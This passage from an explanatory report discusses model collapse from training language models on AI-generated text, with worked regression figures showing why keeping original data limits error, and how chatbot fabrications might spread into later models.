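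Real models add errors of their own. In the main experiment, the researchers took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They had it write a continuation for every passage, trained another copy on those continuations, and repeated the process. Given a test passage about medieval church towers, the first model produced a muddled account of architecture, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

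When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, performance fell only slightly. This result got less attention than the jackrabbit example, but it suggested that collapse depends heavily on whether the original data is kept.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. Most earlier experiments discarded all the old text after each generation of models. On the web, however, old pages usually remain when new AI text appears, and developers can keep the text they have already collected.

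In one experiment, researchers trained a series of small language models on short children's stories. When they replaced the training stories with each model's output, the next model got worse at predicting the original stories. When they added the output to the existing stories instead, the next model's error stayed the same or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first data set, whether or not people wrote it.

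They also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model that estimates a set of numbers from noisy observations. Suppose a model has to estimate d numbers from T observations, and the random noise in each observation has variance σ². Under the paper's assumptions, the first model's average squared error is

σ²d / (T − d − 1)

With ten numbers to estimate, 111 observations and a noise variance of 1, that is 10/100, or 0.1. This model then generates 111 new observations with fresh noise, and the next model learns from them.

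If the new observations replace the old, each generation adds another 0.1 to the error, and the tenth model's error is 1.0. If they accumulate, the second batch makes up only half of the data, the third a third, and so on. Because the error is squared, the noise from the second batch adds only a quarter as much as the first, and the noise from the third adds a ninth. For the tenth model, the error is therefore

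0.1 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100) ≈ 0.155

The error is about 1.55 times the first model's, compared with ten times when the data are replaced. It never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error, no matter how many generations follow.

The paper also considers a case in which each model learns only from its predecessor's output, but the amount of output grows with each generation. This helps separate the benefit of more data from the benefit of keeping the original data. Here, successive batches of noise add 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a sum that grows slowly but without limit.

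| Model | Old data replaced | Replaced with ever larger sets | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5th | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error. More data slows the growth of the error, but it still grows without limit unless the original data is kept.

Language models are far more complicated than linear regression, and the largest may behave differently even though the proof and the story experiment agree. In a test with pictures of faces, errors grew slowly even when the researchers kept all the data, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that AI text does some harm even when error is limited, since a model trained on accumulated data performs worse than one trained only on real data, as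 the regression figures also show.

### Disagreements about collapse

Some of the dispute comes from how researchers define "collapse". In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with images, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues called it evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

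Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely, because developers do not delete their real data. Two of them had also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so this is partly a defence of their earlier result. The group still expects models to lose some rare material, and says nobody knows how much or how fast.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a less reassuring proof, by another team, that even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. This is consistent with the regression result, because an error that stops falling is still limited. But a developer who has paid for ten times as much data would want the error to keep falling.

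A model's average score can also hide damage from training on synthetic data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on accumulated synthetic data and separately tested the skills needed for school mathematics problems. The model tended to get better at skills it already had and worse at those it had barely learned.

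### Why collapse says little about a single false fact

Model collapse is a decline in a model's output as a whole. Researchers measure it by the average error or the variety of the output, and neither might change if a model learned one false date. The poisoned medical model kept its scores on standard tests even though it had learned false information.

Early collapse would also work against most fabrications, because a claim that appears on one page is rare, and the calculation for the rare disease applies to it whether it is true or false. If Hunter deButts, Woodrow Wilson's supposed brother-in-law, appeared in one sentence in a million, there would be the same 37% chance of losing him in the next generation.

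Shumailov and colleagues found that later models wrote things the original model would never have produced. This is the closest link between collapse and fabrication, and some researchers include it in their definition of collapse. It shows that new errors appear over generations of models, but not that a particular invented fact passes from one model to the next.

Keeping the original data protects against collapse but does not remove a falsehood already in that data. If a developer's archive contains the bad scan from 1959, keeping the archive also keeps the phrase.

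Dataset builders now use language models to rewrite web pages into more training text, which could strengthen errors. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a set of 486 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whose builders combine the rewritten pages with the originals to avoid collapse. A faithful rewrite of a page with a false claim would repeat the claim in new words, and removing duplicates might not catch it. Chang and colleagues found that different wordings of a fact helped a model recall it when the question was also reworded.

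A fabrication can also spread without entering any model's training data. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes the technical loop of retraining from a social one, in which people and institutions decide which AI-generated statements to keep and repeat. The invented quotations in newspapers spread through the social loop, without any need for retraining.

### AI text on the web and in training data

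In February 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's models generated about 100 billion words a day. Schaeffer and colleagues put that at a thousandth of all the words people produce. It amounts to about 36.5 trillion words a year, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. But most of OpenAI's words went to individual users, and crawlers could reach only those that somebody published.

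Published text is therefore a better guide. For example, 9% of new American newspaper articles were at least partly AI-written. That figure covers only one kind of site, and the proportion in a training set could be higher or lower. A developer who filters strictly might keep the newspapers and discard thousands of automatically generated sites. A developer who collects only recent pages would get more AI text than one who includes older material.

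Developers have enough text to be selective about what they train on. By one estimate, about a quadrillion tokens of text are suitable for training, and Llama 3's 15 trillion would be 1.5% of that. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the leading companies already hold large collections from before chatbots became common. Those collections contain almost no chatbot fabrications, but a model trained only on them would have no information about later events.

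For newer text, a developer can try to detect and exclude AI writing. This could reduce the risk of collapse, but it would miss many of the most harmful fabrications. In the Ars Technica article, only the invented quotations came from a chatbot, so a detector would probably classify the whole page as human writing. Filtering would also remove accurate AI-written articles.

Blocking a known error by keyword has a similar weakness. Snoswell and colleagues note that a filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also remove articles that explain why the phrase is wrong. A model trained on the filtered text might not repeat the phrase, but a student who had found it in a paper could not use the model to learn that it was an error.

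Developers can also keep adding new text written by people. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes adding such text and keeping old data as the two main strategies against collapse. Neither strategy prevents a journalist from copying a chatbot's fabricated claim into an article that then counts as new human text.

### What it would take to follow one fabrication all the way

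None of the AI fabrications discussed so far has been traced all the way from a chatbot's answer, through publication and reuse, into a later model's training. The newspaper cases mostly end with publication or a correction. Chatbots' citations of Grokipedia are evidence only that they retrieved its text, not that they were trained on it. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" very probably passed from published text into models, but it began with scanning and translation errors. In Chang's experiment, one model's inventions changed another model, but the researchers added those inventions to the training data themselves.

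A complete case would need a record of the original chatbot answer, such as a saved conversation, and dated copies of the pages that repeated it. It would also need a later model that produces the false statement with web search turned off, and an earlier version of the same model, trained before those pages were published, that does not. Otherwise, the later model may be making the same mistake again. ChatGPT repeatedly gave Lopatto false answers about presidential pardons, so a new model that names Hunter deButts might have learned about him from an article or might have generated the name again.

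Nonexistent references would make better markers because models rarely invent the same one twice. If several papers had copied a false reference and a model without web access completed its title, authors and journal, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence. With an open model such as OLMo, researchers could then search the training data for papers containing the reference.
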